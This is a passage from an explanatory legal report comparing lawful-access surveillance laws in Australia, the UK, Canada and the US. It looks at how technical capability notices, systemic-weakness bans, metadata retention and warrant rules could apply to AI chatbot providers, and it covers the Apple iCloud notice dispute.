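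But even a weakness aimed at one person is banned if it is likely to "jeopardise the security of any information held by any other person". A weakness does this if it creates "a material risk" that an unauthorised third party could access otherwise secure information. The Act specifies that the ban covers building "a new decryption capability" and doing anything that would make "systemic methods of authentication or encryption less effective".

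These words could be hard to apply to cases like the special iPhone software that the FBI wanted in 2016. Software for one attacker's phone looks selective, but it might create a material risk for other iPhone owners if a thief could steal it and adapt it to unlock their phones. The answer would depend on engineering details, such as whether the software could run on any other phone, and on how likely a decision-maker thought theft was.

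The ban matters much less for an ordinary chatbot, because the provider can export one suspect's log without weakening any encryption or login. It is less clear whether the ban would allow a permanent portal through which police could open any account. A company could reasonably argue that the portal makes authentication less effective by adding a second way into every account. The government could reply that a properly secured portal leaves users' own logins as strong as before. The company's argument seems better, but nothing in Part 15 addresses it directly.

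### Interception, data retention and the need for a warrant

Two further limits apply only to capability notices. A capability notice cannot make a company that supplies a telecommunications service build the means to intercept communications under an interception warrant or to deliver them to an agency. Separate Australian legislation covers those duties. A capability notice also cannot make a company keep the metadata covered by Australia's two-year retention scheme for the services in that scheme, or make an internet provider keep its customers' browsing history.

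The text of these limits gives less protection than the Department of Home Affairs' summary, which says they prevent agencies from extending interception and retention duties to new providers. The interception limit protects companies that supply a "telecommunications service", and a chatbot may not be one, because it answers its users rather than carrying their messages to somebody else. If it isn't, the limit would not stop a capability notice requiring the provider to build a live feed of one account's chats. This is an inference from the wording, and a company could usefully quote the government's own summary against it.

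Even then, police would need a warrant to use the feed. A request or notice has no effect to the extent that it would make a company do something for which the agency itself needs a warrant or other authorisation, but it can make the company help carry out an existing warrant. For this purpose, agencies must assume that Australian warrant laws also apply abroad, so they cannot avoid the rule because the chats are on a server in Oregon. The detective in Sydney needs a warrant for the suspect's chats and can use a notice only to make them easier to obtain or understand.

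### The argument over who decides

Access Now, a digital rights group, called the law "an infamous example of legislation undermining encryption" in its response to an independent review. The law's wording gives this criticism some support. A flaw that affected every user of one popular product might not affect a "whole class of technology", and it would not be aimed at a particular person, so it could fall outside both the main definition and the extra protection for bystanders. The separate rules on decryption and authentication would cover many such flaws, but perhaps not all.

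Critics have complained even more about who applies these words. A police chief can decide that an assistance notice is lawful, and the Attorney-General can do the same for a capability notice. In *TOLA transcript public hearing day 2* (2020), the Law Council of Australia, which represents the country's lawyers, argued that an independent judicial officer should review notices before agencies issue them. It also worried that agencies could use the powers for lesser offences and that the public would learn little about how often they did so.

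The government replied that the existing conditions and oversight worked. It also argued that agencies obtain content through a warrant, and that a notice gives them only the technical access they need to understand what they have lawfully obtained.

James Renwick, then the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), whose office reviews Australia's security laws, rejected that distinction in *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018*. He thought the virtual world needed stronger safeguards than the physical one, because people must be able to trust digital systems and because technology's effects are wide and hard to foresee. The government's answer also has a simpler problem. A judge who issues a warrant decides whether police may read one suspect's data, but need not consider what an agency will ask the company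 to do to its product or how that might affect the product's other users.

Companies can complain to an oversight body and, according to the Department of Home Affairs, challenge a decision in court, which strengthens the government's case. The technical assessment is also a serious safeguard, but a company has to ask for it, and it is available only for capability notices, not assistance notices.

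### How often agencies use the powers

The Department of Home Affairs reports that interception agencies gave companies 58 technical assistance requests in 2024–25 and no notices of either kind. New South Wales Police gave 43 of the requests. Homicide accounted for 23, illicit drugs for 11 and terrorism for two. Agencies obtained 2,726 interception warrants in the same year.

The year before, there were 60 requests and two technical assistance notices, and the federal police issued both notices. InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance* reported that they were the force's first and that only New South Wales Police had used the compulsory powers before. InnovationAus' *Use of encryption powers doubles but still no terrorism cases* counted 66 uses in an earlier year, twice the previous year's total. The department recorded no capability notices in 2023–24 or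 2024–25.

These numbers suggest that companies mostly help voluntarily, although a company that knows an agency can compel it has a good reason to agree. The figures are incomplete. The Act requires the annual report to count only requests and notices involving interception agencies, so the report can omit ASIO's use of the powers. It also does not name the companies, so the public cannot tell whether any of them makes AI.

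The published counts of requests differ. Cyber Daily reported that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who inspects agencies' use of the powers, had found 69 requests in 2023–24 rather than 60. The Ombudsman also found agencies asking companies for the same help, perhaps because the secrecy rules prevented them from knowing about each other's requests. iTnews' *Police agencies duplicate technical requests to comms providers* reports that the Ombudsman also criticised the Queensland and federal police for requesting access they already had. These failings are fairly minor, but they weaken the case for such strict secrecy.

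### What has changed since the reviews

Renwick concluded that the powers were necessary, or likely to be, with two exceptions. He thought they would be proportionate only if Parliament adopted his central recommendations. These would have moved decisions on both kinds of notice from agency heads and the Attorney-General to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. A new Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a retired judge with access to technical advice, would have helped the tribunal. He also wanted Parliament to amend the definition of systemic weakness, but recommended little change to voluntary requests.

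According to the National Law Review, he also recommended that an individual employee not count as a provider. Otherwise an agency might approach an engineer rather than the company.

The Attorney-General said he would wait for a review by the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) before responding, according to the law firm Holding Redlich. The committee then made 29 recommendations and advised keeping the powers with more safeguards and oversight, as it announced in *Review of TOLA Assistance and Access Regime*. The committee's undated *Government Response* page lists no reply.

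By April 2025 Parliament had not made the central changes that Renwick wanted. Agency heads still issued assistance notices and the Attorney-General still issued capability notices, without the independent approval that Renwick considered essential. The definition still included "whole class of technology", and there was still no exclusion for employees. Parliament did adopt one of his recommendations, which was to let anti-corruption bodies use the powers. The Act lists these bodies by name, although the Department of Home Affairs wrote in its annual report that they were excluded.

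A wider rewrite of Australia's surveillance laws may reopen the question. The Parliamentary Library's digest of the *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2025* reported that Home Affairs was working on a single Act for electronic surveillance. The bill dealt with other statutes. The recommendation for a single Act proposed replacing two surveillance statutes and parts of the law governing ASIO, but did not mention Part 15.

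## What can the UK order under its Investigatory Powers Act?

The UK can issue its own technical capability notices under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. Unlike Australia's, these notices need a senior judge's approval before they bind a company. In November 2026 a tribunal confirmed, against the government's wishes, that Apple had received one.

### Warrants and notices

Under the Act, a warrant gives permission to read someone's messages, while a technical capability notice obliges a company to develop and maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives. The notice itself authorises no surveillance, as Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape*.

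Suppose the National Crime Agency suspects a man in Leeds of planning a poisoning and wants to see his chatbot conversations as he types them. It needs an interception warrant. If the company can't copy one account's chats to the agency as they happen, the Home Secretary might give the company a notice requiring it to build a tool that can. The warrant would cover only this man for a limited time, but the tool would remain available for use with later suspects.

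Under the Act, interception also includes giving an outsider the content of a stored message. Anyone who intercepts messages in the UK without lawful authority can go to prison for up to two years. But a court order or another legal power to obtain information gives enough authority to intercept stored messages, so police who only want last month's chats may not need an interception warrant.

According to Keenan and Basri, a UK notice can require a company to be able to remove encryption that it applied itself. Australia's capability notices cannot make a company develop the ability to remove encryption. The UK Home Secretary can't invent a new kind of obligation for one company, though, because regulations list the permitted kinds. The government's draft of *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2017* set them out in schedules that both Houses of Parliament had to approve.

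Under the Act, the Home Secretary can also issue national security notices, which are vaguer. They can require an operator in the UK to take any steps she considers necessary for national security, such as helping an intelligence agency work more securely. She cannot use one mainly to do something that needs a warrant. Under *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, anything a notice requires is lawful for all purposes, which would presumably protect the company if a customer sued. A separate kind of notice requires companies to retain metadata.

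### Who has to approve a notice

The Act's *Further provision about notices under section 252 or 253* requires the Home Secretary to consult the company before giving it a technical capability notice or a national security notice. She must also consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost, and whether the company can technically comply.

A technical capability notice must be necessary to ensure that a company can give the help that a warrant or similar authorisation may demand, and what it requires must be proportionate to the aim. For example, making the company build a live feed would be harder to justify if the agency in Leeds could do its job with a copy of the man's log each morning.

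A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, reviews the Home Secretary's conclusions on both tests. Commissioners apply the principles courts use to review government decisions, so they do not simply decide the matter afresh. A Commissioner who refuses a notice must give written reasons. The Home Secretary can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Judicial Commissioners, to decide instead.

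This procedure is close to the independent approval that Renwick wanted Australia to adopt. But the Act has no equivalent of Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses. Whoever decides on a notice must consider less intrusive alternatives and the public interest in secure telecommunication systems. They may still decide that national security or fighting serious crime matters more. A judge who thought a notice would weaken security for millions of people could not refuse it for that reason alone.

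### What changed in 2024

The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* mostly strengthened the government's position. Companies under a notice already had to tell the government about changes that might affect their obligations. The government can now require companies that have never received a notice to report relevant changes, including technical ones that might affect lawful access, before making them. An AI company that planned to stop storing chats, or to store them in a form it could not read, might have to tell the Home Office before it told its customers. This would give officials time to prepare a notice while the company could still read the data.

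The amendments also restrict what a company can do while it disputes a notice. A company can ask the Home Secretary to review a notice and need not comply with the disputed part during the review. The Home Secretary must consult a Judicial Commissioner and the Technical Advisory Board, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve a decision to confirm or vary the notice. The government worried that a company might use the delay to launch a product that cut off existing access, so the company now may not make any change that would harm that access until the review ends. Even a notice that the company eventually defeats could therefore delay stronger encryption until then, although the government can set a time limit for the review by regulation.

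The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* has always allowed the Home Secretary to give technical capability notices to people and companies outside the UK and to require action there. The 2024 amendments are meant to cover every part of a corporate group, wherever it is, and to let her give one company a notice about another company's capabilities. She could presumably give the London subsidiary of an American AI company a notice about servers that its parent runs in Oregon.

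Enforcing a notice might be harder. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* as Parliament passed it, British courts could enforce a notice against a company abroad only if it related to interception or to obtaining metadata. An injunction also has little effect on a company with no staff or assets in Britain, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London.

As a safeguard for companies, the amendments also make a notice expire two years after it is given, varied or renewed, unless the Home Secretary renews it with a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

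### Is a chatbot a telecommunications service?

An AI company can receive one of these notices only if it counts as a telecommunications operator. Section 261 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* defines that term through several others:

- A **telecommunication system** exists to help transmit communications by electrical or electromagnetic energy. The internet is plainly one.
- A **telecommunications service** gives people access to such a system and facilities for using it, even if someone else owns the system. This includes any service that "consists in or includes facilitating the creation, management or storage of communications" that travel, or may travel, over one.
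- A **telecommunications operator** provides such a service to people in the UK, or controls or provides a system that is at least partly in the UK or under control from there.
- A **communication** includes data of any description, and signals that pass "between a person and a thing".

The Act's definition of a communication covers data that passes between a person and a thing, so it includes the man's question about antifreeze even though he typed it to a machine.

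It is less certain whether the chatbot is a telecommunications service, because these definitions do not mention AI and the answer has to be inferred from their wording. A company that keeps prompts and replies does seem to provide a service that includes storing communications, and it also helps to create them. For example, if a tenant asks Claude to draft an email to her landlord, the draft is a communication that may travel over the internet. The argument about creating communications would also apply to a service with zero data retention, which does not keep the text it creates.

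The government would probably win an argument over whether a chatbot is a telecommunications service. The British definition does not require a service to carry messages to a third party, and the word "includes" means that storage need only be part of what the service does. A company's lawyer could object that this reading is too broad, because it would also cover a pizza shop's website that stored customers' messages about their orders. The lawyer might add that a telecommunications company carries messages for other people, whereas a chatbot company receives them itself. US law draws a similar line, as CALEA excludes information services from its wiretap duties.

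A developer that only publishes open weights has a better case that it is not an operator. The UK's definition of an operator has no separate category for software suppliers, unlike Australia's law, and publishing a file is not obviously a service for creating or storing communications.

If the Act covers chatbot companies, a technical capability notice could plausibly require an export tool, a live feed from one account, or the continued ability to decrypt stored logs. Each would help the company carry out a warrant.

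### The first notice to Apple

The only notice that the public knows much about concerns iCloud, Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple holds the keys to its customers' iCloud data and can decrypt it in response to a lawful request, much as an ordinary chatbot company can with its logs. Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that keeps the keys to backups, photos, notes and some other data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if it receives a warrant.

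In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the UK had ordered Apple to maintain access to iCloud data belonging to users anywhere in the world. Within weeks Apple stopped new users in the UK from turning on Advanced Data Protection, and told those already using it that they would eventually have to turn it off. Apple did not cite such an order as the reason, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that the law would have forbidden it to do so.

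Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, suggests that Apple in effect complied by withdrawing the feature. That would make sense for British customers, because Apple would hold their keys again. But withdrawing it would not have satisfied an order for worldwide access, because a user in France could still turn the feature on.

Apple brought a case against the Home Secretary in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government argued that even the "bare details of the case", including Apple's name, had to stay secret. After a private hearing in March 2025, the tribunal rejected that argument and published the details in April. Computer Weekly reported that the tribunal also answered a letter asking it to let Apple discuss the notice with the US Congress, saying it had no power to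 do so.

The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty brought their own claim with two individuals. In July 2025 the tribunal decided to hear as much as possible of both cases in public on "assumed facts", as Privacy International describes in *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders*. The judges would decide the law as if an agreed set of facts were true, without the government admitting that they were. The tribunal refused WhatsApp's request to intervene.

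### The narrower second notice

American politicians were angry about the reported order. Donald Trump said it was like something you hear about with China. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data.

The *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order within weeks, in September. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* repeats the newspaper's report that this order applied only to users in the UK. In October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change of circumstances", presumably that the government had replaced the notice Apple was challenging. The tribunal had not decided whether that notice was lawful.

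Apple filed a new claim in July 2026. The campaign groups' claim had continued in the meantime, with a hearing due that December. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) recorded that all parties now thought a December hearing impractical and expected to agree on arrangements for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

A notice that covers only British users might satisfy the US government, but other governments could still demand the same for their own citizens, as the cryptographers warned. So far, the known harm in the UK is the loss of an optional protection, Apple's Advanced Data Protection. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), new users in the UK still could not turn it on as of 21 November 2026, and nobody had reported a deadline for existing users to turn it off. Apple says it has never built a back door or master key.

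### Why the government lost on secrecy

British governments normally "neither confirm nor deny" that a notice exists. The policy works only if officials apply it consistently. If they denied false reports but stayed silent about true ones, people could infer from their silence that a report was true.

The tribunal's rules forbid it from publishing anything that would damage national security, and judges usually accept the government's view of what would cause such damage. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that this deference depends on the judges' confidence in how the government reached its view. In an earlier case, a court learned that the Security Service, MI5, had given false evidence. According to Keenan and Basri, courts have recently become more demanding about the government's national security claims.

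On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), three judges ruled that the government had failed to show that confirming the notice would do damage. *The Times* and the *Financial Times* had already quoted government sources about the notice. The Home Office claimed that its inquiries had found no source for the leaks, but gave no details. The judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings. The government had also allowed Apple to discuss the matter with the US vice president and attorney general while forbidding further discussion with Congress.

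The judges concluded that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice. They noted that a person could find out about it by asking Google's chatbot, according to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had helped police and intelligence agencies for several years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". That is a fair description for data to which Apple already holds the keys, but Apple had no such ability for much of the data of people who had turned on Advanced Data Protection. The spokesperson also argued that judges can authorise searches of homes, parcels and cars, and that elected governments and independent judges, rather than technology companies, should decide questions of public safety. This is a reasonable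 argument for warrants, but a warrant to search one home doesn't limit how other people can protect theirs, whereas the dispute with Apple has left every new iCloud user in the UK without the option of stronger encryption.

### What the tribunal has still to decide

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and has not published what it requires. The claim that the notice covers only British users therefore comes from press reports. The judges agreed that releasing all the material would damage national security, but they will decide later which details the public can see.

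Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public. One is about whether a notice can cover interception outside the UK. The government can point out that the Act expressly allows notices to require things to be done abroad, but that general power may not extend to interception. This matters to American AI companies because their servers may well be in the United States.

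Apple also disputes whether the government can use the power to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on this point, the government might still be able to use a notice to make an ordinary chatbot company build an export tool, because the company can already read the chats. The government would find it harder to stop a company from introducing a service whose chats the company could not read. If Apple loses, any AI company planning such a service would risk receiving a similar notice.

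The tribunal will also have to consider whether the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its purpose requires. It may never decide that question, because the government can withdraw the notice or settle the case, and Apple's first claim ended without an answer.

### Could an AI company receive a notice in secret?

If an AI company received a notice, the public probably wouldn't find out. The law forbids the company and its staff to reveal a notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission, and the 2024 amendments allow the government to enforce this ban through civil proceedings. Companies in Australia may publish how many requests and notices they receive, but a British company that reported receiving even one notice would be revealing its existence.

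Freedom of information law is unlikely to help. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office upheld the Home Office's refusal to confirm or deny that it held information about the Apple notice, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reports each year on the use of surveillance powers, but the prime minister can leave out any part whose publication would harm national security or the public interest.

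Secrecy does have a purpose, because some criminals would switch chatbots if they knew which one could send police a live feed. GCHQ officials played down that danger in their 2018 essay on exceptional access, arguing that criminals would not simply switch services and that the details of any scheme would probably come out anyway. Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer quoted by Martin, argues that a notice that could remove encryption from millions of people is unlike a live operation and should not get the same protection. He seems right that the existence of such a notice should not be protected in the same way, but its technical details are more sensitive because they might help a hacker as well as a suspect.

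The tribunal ruled in November that the government could not keep its notice to Apple secret after briefing newspapers about it and letting Apple talk to the White House. It did not hold that all notices must be public, so the ruling would help the public only in a similar case. If officials said nothing about a notice to OpenAI, and OpenAI complied, no judge would have any reason to consider the matter in public.

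Apple's customers also had a clue, because a security setting disappeared from their phones. Most chatbot companies can already read their users' conversations, so they would have no such setting to withdraw. If a notice required one of them to build a faster way to export chats, its users would see no difference.

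## What would Canada's Lawful Access Act require?

Canada's public safety minister introduced Bill C-22, the *Lawful Access Act, 2026*, on 12 March 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-22, 45th Parliament, 1st session*. The government drafted the bill when chatbots were already in wide use, whereas Australia and the UK wrote the core of their laws before ChatGPT was released.

The House of Commons passed the bill on 18 June. A motion adopted the day before had restricted debate and limited further amendments, according to Song and Graham's *Bill C-22* (2026). The opposition parties had wanted to address privacy concerns, Global News reported in *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* (2026). On 3 December the Senate passed the bill with amendments, by 58 votes to 6, and sent it back to the House, according to Geist's *I Obviously Believe It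 Can* (2026). Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has testified in favour of changing the bill. As of 4 December the House still had to decide whether to accept the Senate's amendments, so the bill was not yet law.

### Faster access to data that companies already hold

Part 1 of the bill, "Timely Access to Data and Information", deals with disclosure orders. Much of the government's case is about delay. Among other things, Part 1 would give companies less time to ask for a review of an order to produce data. Supporters in the Senate said police had wanted a lawful access framework for more than two decades.

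Part 1 would also create a court order for subscriber information, such as the name behind an account. According to Fasken's *The Government of Canada introduces Bill C-22* (2026), the order could go to any "person who provides services to the public". A detective who had the username of a ChatGPT account could use it to get the owner's name, but not the chats. Geist (2026), in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, objects that the order requires only the lowest threshold in Canadian criminal law, and that officials confirmed it could apply to a daycare. He would require the higher standard of reasonable grounds to believe and limit the order to telecommunications companies, a limit that might well exclude chatbots.

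A judge could also authorise police to ask a foreign company for subscriber information or transmission data, which is roughly the metadata of a communication. Police could use such requests with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American. Part 1 does not extend these requests to prompts and replies.

None of these requirements would make a company report a worrying conversation that police have not asked about. The Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia raised this issue.

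### Why "electronic service" seems to include chatbots

Part 2 would enact a separate law containing the capability mandates. It covers "electronic service providers" that serve people in Canada or do at least some of their business there. The June text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026) defines an electronic service as one that involves "the creation, recording, storage, processing, transmission, reception, emission or making available of information" in electronic, digital or any other intangible form.

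A hosted chatbot does nearly everything on this list. When a student in Halifax asks Claude to explain photosynthesis, Anthropic's computers receive the question, process it, create an answer and send it back, and they usually store both. Any one of these activities would probably be enough to meet the definition. This is an inference from the wording, since the definition doesn't mention AI, but it is hard to see how a chatbot company could dispute it. In the UK, the company could object that it doesn't carry other people's messages, but that objection would fail in Canada because the bill covers much more than communications services.

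The definition also seems to cover API providers, which process information, and cloud hosts, which store it. A developer that publishes open weights on its own website may be a provider too, because it makes information available in digital form.

A pizza shop that takes orders online may also count as a provider. Because the definition is so broad, the bill gives most providers few duties until the government singles them out. But if the minister asks, any provider must give police or the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) reasonable help to test equipment that might be used for access. The tests must not expose personal information.

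### Core providers and everyone else

A core provider is a company in a class that cabinet lists in a schedule to the new law. The schedule in the June text is blank, so nobody can yet tell whether it will include AI companies. Cabinet can fill it in by regulation, without going back to Parliament.

Cabinet could then make core providers build and maintain tools for extracting and organising data, install equipment, notify the minister about these capabilities, and retain metadata. The minister could impose the same duties on a single company, whether or not it belongs to a listed class:

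| | Regulation for core providers | Ministerial order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes it | Cabinet | The Minister of Public Safety |
| Whom it binds | Companies in a listed class | One company, listed or not |
| Independent approval | None | The Intelligence Commissioner |
| Time limit | None for the regulation as a whole | Two years at most |
| The company's chance to object | It can apply for a temporary exemption | The minister must hear it before making the order |
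| Secrecy | Regulations are normally public | The company may not reveal the order without permission |

Being left off the schedule therefore gives an AI company little protection. The minister could, for example, order OpenAI to build a tool for exporting one account's chats. The bill's definition of access includes interception, so an order might also require a live feed of those chats. Police would still need a warrant or similar authority to use either.

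The Intelligence Commissioner, who already reviews certain authorisations for Canada's intelligence agencies, would decide whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable. This resembles the judge's review in the UK and is more than Australia offers. But a regulation could bind dozens of companies without any such review. The government could reasonably answer that companies can challenge a public regulation openly, whereas a secret order needs an independent check. Even so, publishing a regulation doesn't ensure that anyone outside cabinet weighs the security risk.

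These powers are poorly suited to changing a model's safeguards. In the June text, the English list of subjects for regulations looks complete, but the French introduces it with *notamment* ("in particular"), which suggests that cabinet could add others. Canadian courts give both versions equal authority. Even if cabinet can add subjects, the law's stated purpose is to help authorised people access information, and making a model answer questions about poisons would not do that.

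### What six months of metadata would show about a chatbot user

The government's first lawful access bill, C-2, had no retention mandate. Bill C-22 does, and in June the House of Commons public safety committee cut its retention period from one year to six months (*Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access*, 2026; Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part 2*, 2026). The committee also added a rule that a category of metadata can be subject to retention only if cabinet considers it "essential" for effective and timely investigations.

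A regulation could not make a company retain anything that would reveal content, which the bill defines as the "substance, meaning or purpose" of the information transmitted. It also could not make a company retain data that would reveal a person's web browsing history or social media activities.

Suppose the man who asked ChatGPT about antifreeze lives in Toronto. The retained data might show that his account connected from a particular IP address at 11:40 pm, exchanged eight messages and stopped at 11:46, but it could not show what he asked. Some records are harder to classify. A safety score labelled "poisoning" is data about the chat, but it reveals the subject, so the content exclusion would probably cover it, along with the title that a chatbot writes for a saved conversation. If the chatbot opened a vet's website for him, a list of the pages it visited might count as browsing history.

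This adds little when the provider still has the chat, because police with a warrant can get the conversation itself. It matters more for deleted chats, temporary chats and services with zero data retention. Police could learn that the man had used the chatbot that night even if no record of his question survived. Metadata can also be revealing when a service has only one use. Police would learn a lot about somebody from six months of late-night connections to a chatbot for people leaving abusive partners, even without seeing any prompts.

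The most heated argument in the Senate was over data that companies do not already collect. Senator Colin Deacon proposed limiting the mandate to metadata that providers already collect. Officials replied that this "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation" (Geist, 2026, *The Bill C-22 Surveillance Map*). Their example was signals between phones and cell towers, which can show where a phone has been but which companies do not always keep. The committee defeated the amendment 8–5, and the full Senate rejected it 38–32 on 2 December (Geist, 2026, *The Bill C-22 Metadata Debate*).

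An assistant commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) told senators that every provider has metadata passing through its systems, and that it "becomes problematic" when a company says collecting it does not fit its business model. Before requiring such a company to collect metadata, the government would have to list the company's class or issue an order, and call the data essential. Geist (2026) therefore goes a bit too far in concluding, in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, that these companies would have to collect the data or leave Canada. But the officials' answers make clear that an AI company could not rely on having chosen to log less to avoid such a requirement.

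Police have a reasonable argument for some retention, because they often learn of a crime weeks later and a warrant cannot recover records that no longer exist. But that doesn't show that they need six months. Geist says there is little evidence that the mandate is necessary, and wants Parliament to drop it or cap it at 30 days. Geist (2026) reports in *No Compromise* that police groups dismissed a shorter period.

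### The systemic vulnerability clause

A provider does not have to obey a rule or order to the extent that doing so would require it to introduce a "systemic vulnerability" or leave one unfixed. The June text defined this as a weakness in a service's electronic protections that created "a credible risk, based on recognized international technical standards" of someone accessing secure information without the right to. The definition excluded any risk that "relates only to" information about people covered by a warrant or similar authority.

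The government relies heavily on this clause. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, has said that the bill is not meant to create back doors (Bronskill, 2026, *Un comité sénatoriale modifie le projet de loi sur «l'accès légal»*). In briefing notes for his appearance before a House committee in May, officials argued that providers could decline requirements that would introduce a systemic vulnerability. *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026) reports the opposing view of a researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance, who argued that AI-driven cyber threats had changed significantly since June and that communications systems should not be left with weaknesses. The British tests of Claude Mythos Preview support the worry about attackers.

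The Senate committee improved the definition in two ways. It removed the requirement to base the risk on international standards, which a company might have struggled to meet for a new kind of attack. It also extended the definition to cover altering data as well as accessing it. But senators kept the exclusion for people under a warrant.

Geist argues that this exclusion leaves room for the government to make companies build access into their systems. Whether he is right depends on when one measures the risk. A hidden tool installed on every phone but switched on only for suspects could expose everyone if a thief learned to use it. Read literally, then, its risk does not relate "only" to suspects. The government could reply that nobody else faces a risk until police switch it on. The literal reading seems better, but Australia's law is clearer on this point because it expressly protects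 the information of "any other person".

Under the June text, the company may decline to comply, but the minister can disagree, and the bill provides for compliance orders and financial penalties. A start-up with six employees probably would not risk refusing, though a company with good lawyers might.

As in Australia, an ordinary chatbot company could rarely use the clause to refuse an export tool, but it could plausibly argue against a permanent police portal.

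### The decryption clause that Canada borrowed from CALEA

In June the House committee added a clause on decryption. A provider need not decrypt what a user has encrypted unless the provider supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The clause exempts a company that supplies end-to-end encryption but never holds the keys, but it does not exempt a chatbot company that holds the keys to its stored logs.

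The clause leaves open whether the government could make that company redesign its service to hold the keys. On the last day of debate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment stating that Part 2 could not be used to compel providers to decrypt data, or to circumvent, remove or weaken any electronic protection, including end-to-end encryption. The Senate defeated the amendment 49 to 13, with seven abstentions.

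Senator Tony Dean called the amendment another attempt to erode the framework, then said it was unnecessary because the bill did not affect end-to-end encryption. Senator Paula Simons asked how it could be both. "I obviously believe it can," he replied. Dean's position may be defensible, because courts look for a meaning in every clause, so even a redundant one can change how they read the rest. But if the government does not intend to weaken encryption, it would lose little by making a clearer promise.

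Senator Pierre Dalphond pointed out that the decryption clause follows CALEA, the American wiretap law, and asked why Canada should demand less of Google, Apple or Signal than the United States does. Geist answers that CALEA doesn't apply to these companies' messaging services, because it excludes information services, which include electronic messaging. Canada has therefore copied the limit on decryption into a law that applies far more widely. Signal has told committees of both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

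CALEA probably excludes chatbots too, as information services, but Bill C-22 seems to cover them. The bill also expressly allows rules about what equipment a company installs, while CALEA leaves design to the carriers. Dalphond's question would be fair if the bill covered only phone companies.

### Necessary and proportionate

Few critics oppose all new police powers. Leah West, a law professor, told the House of Commons public safety committee in May that Canada needed lawful access reform, but that providers should keep control of access to their systems. "They alone should flip the switch," she said. Other opponents say the bill threatens privacy, breaches the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and puts too much burden on small businesses, according to Bronskill (2026), in *Senate committee makes amendments to Liberal government's 'lawful access' bill*. The government says the bill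 complies with the Charter and gives police the tools to deal with modern crime.

In the June text, cabinet or the minister had to consider a measure's benefits, cost and feasibility, and its effects on users, privacy and cybersecurity. A minister could still impose a measure after finding that it would do severe harm to privacy. The Senate committee voted 10–2 to require cabinet or the minister to be satisfied that every obligation is necessary and proportionate. For example, the minister might have to explain why an AI company that already answered warrants within a day should have to provide a live feed.

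The bill's sponsor and police groups opposed this test. They may fear that companies will use it to challenge every order in court, which would bring back the delays the bill is supposed to end. But UK notices must already meet a similar test, and Geist reasonably asks which obligations the government wants to impose but cannot show are necessary and proportionate.

A vice-president of the Canadian Chamber of Commerce called the Senate committee's amendments significant improvements but said that some concerns of the chamber's members remained, Bronskill reports. The government supported eight of the eleven amendments. It did not support the necessity test, the new definition of systemic vulnerability or an annual report on orders for subscriber information, so the House seems most likely to remove these three.

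If the bill becomes law, Part 1 will take effect 180 days after royal assent. Part 2 has no fixed date. No AI company would have to build anything under Part 2 until cabinet had brought it into force and then either listed AI companies or approached one individually.

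## How do police obtain chatbot conversations today?

Police get chatbot conversations either from a suspect's device or from the company that runs the chatbot. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes an American vandalism case in which the suspect gave officers a passcode and agreed to a search of the phone. The officers found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. Getting conversations from the company depends mostly on US law, because most large providers are American.

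### What the Stored Communications Act requires

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986. A Senate committee worried that, because of the third-party doctrine, the Constitution might not protect data that people kept on another company's computers. Under this doctrine, people lose their constitutional claim to privacy in information they voluntarily give to somebody else. The Supreme Court had applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979.

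The Act covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing, as a cloud host does. What investigators must show either kind of company depends on what they want from it:

- A subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, is enough for basic details such as the customer's name, payment method, login times and IP addresses.
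- A court order is needed for most other records about the account. Investigators must give specific facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing investigation.
- A warrant is needed for the contents of recent messages. A judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

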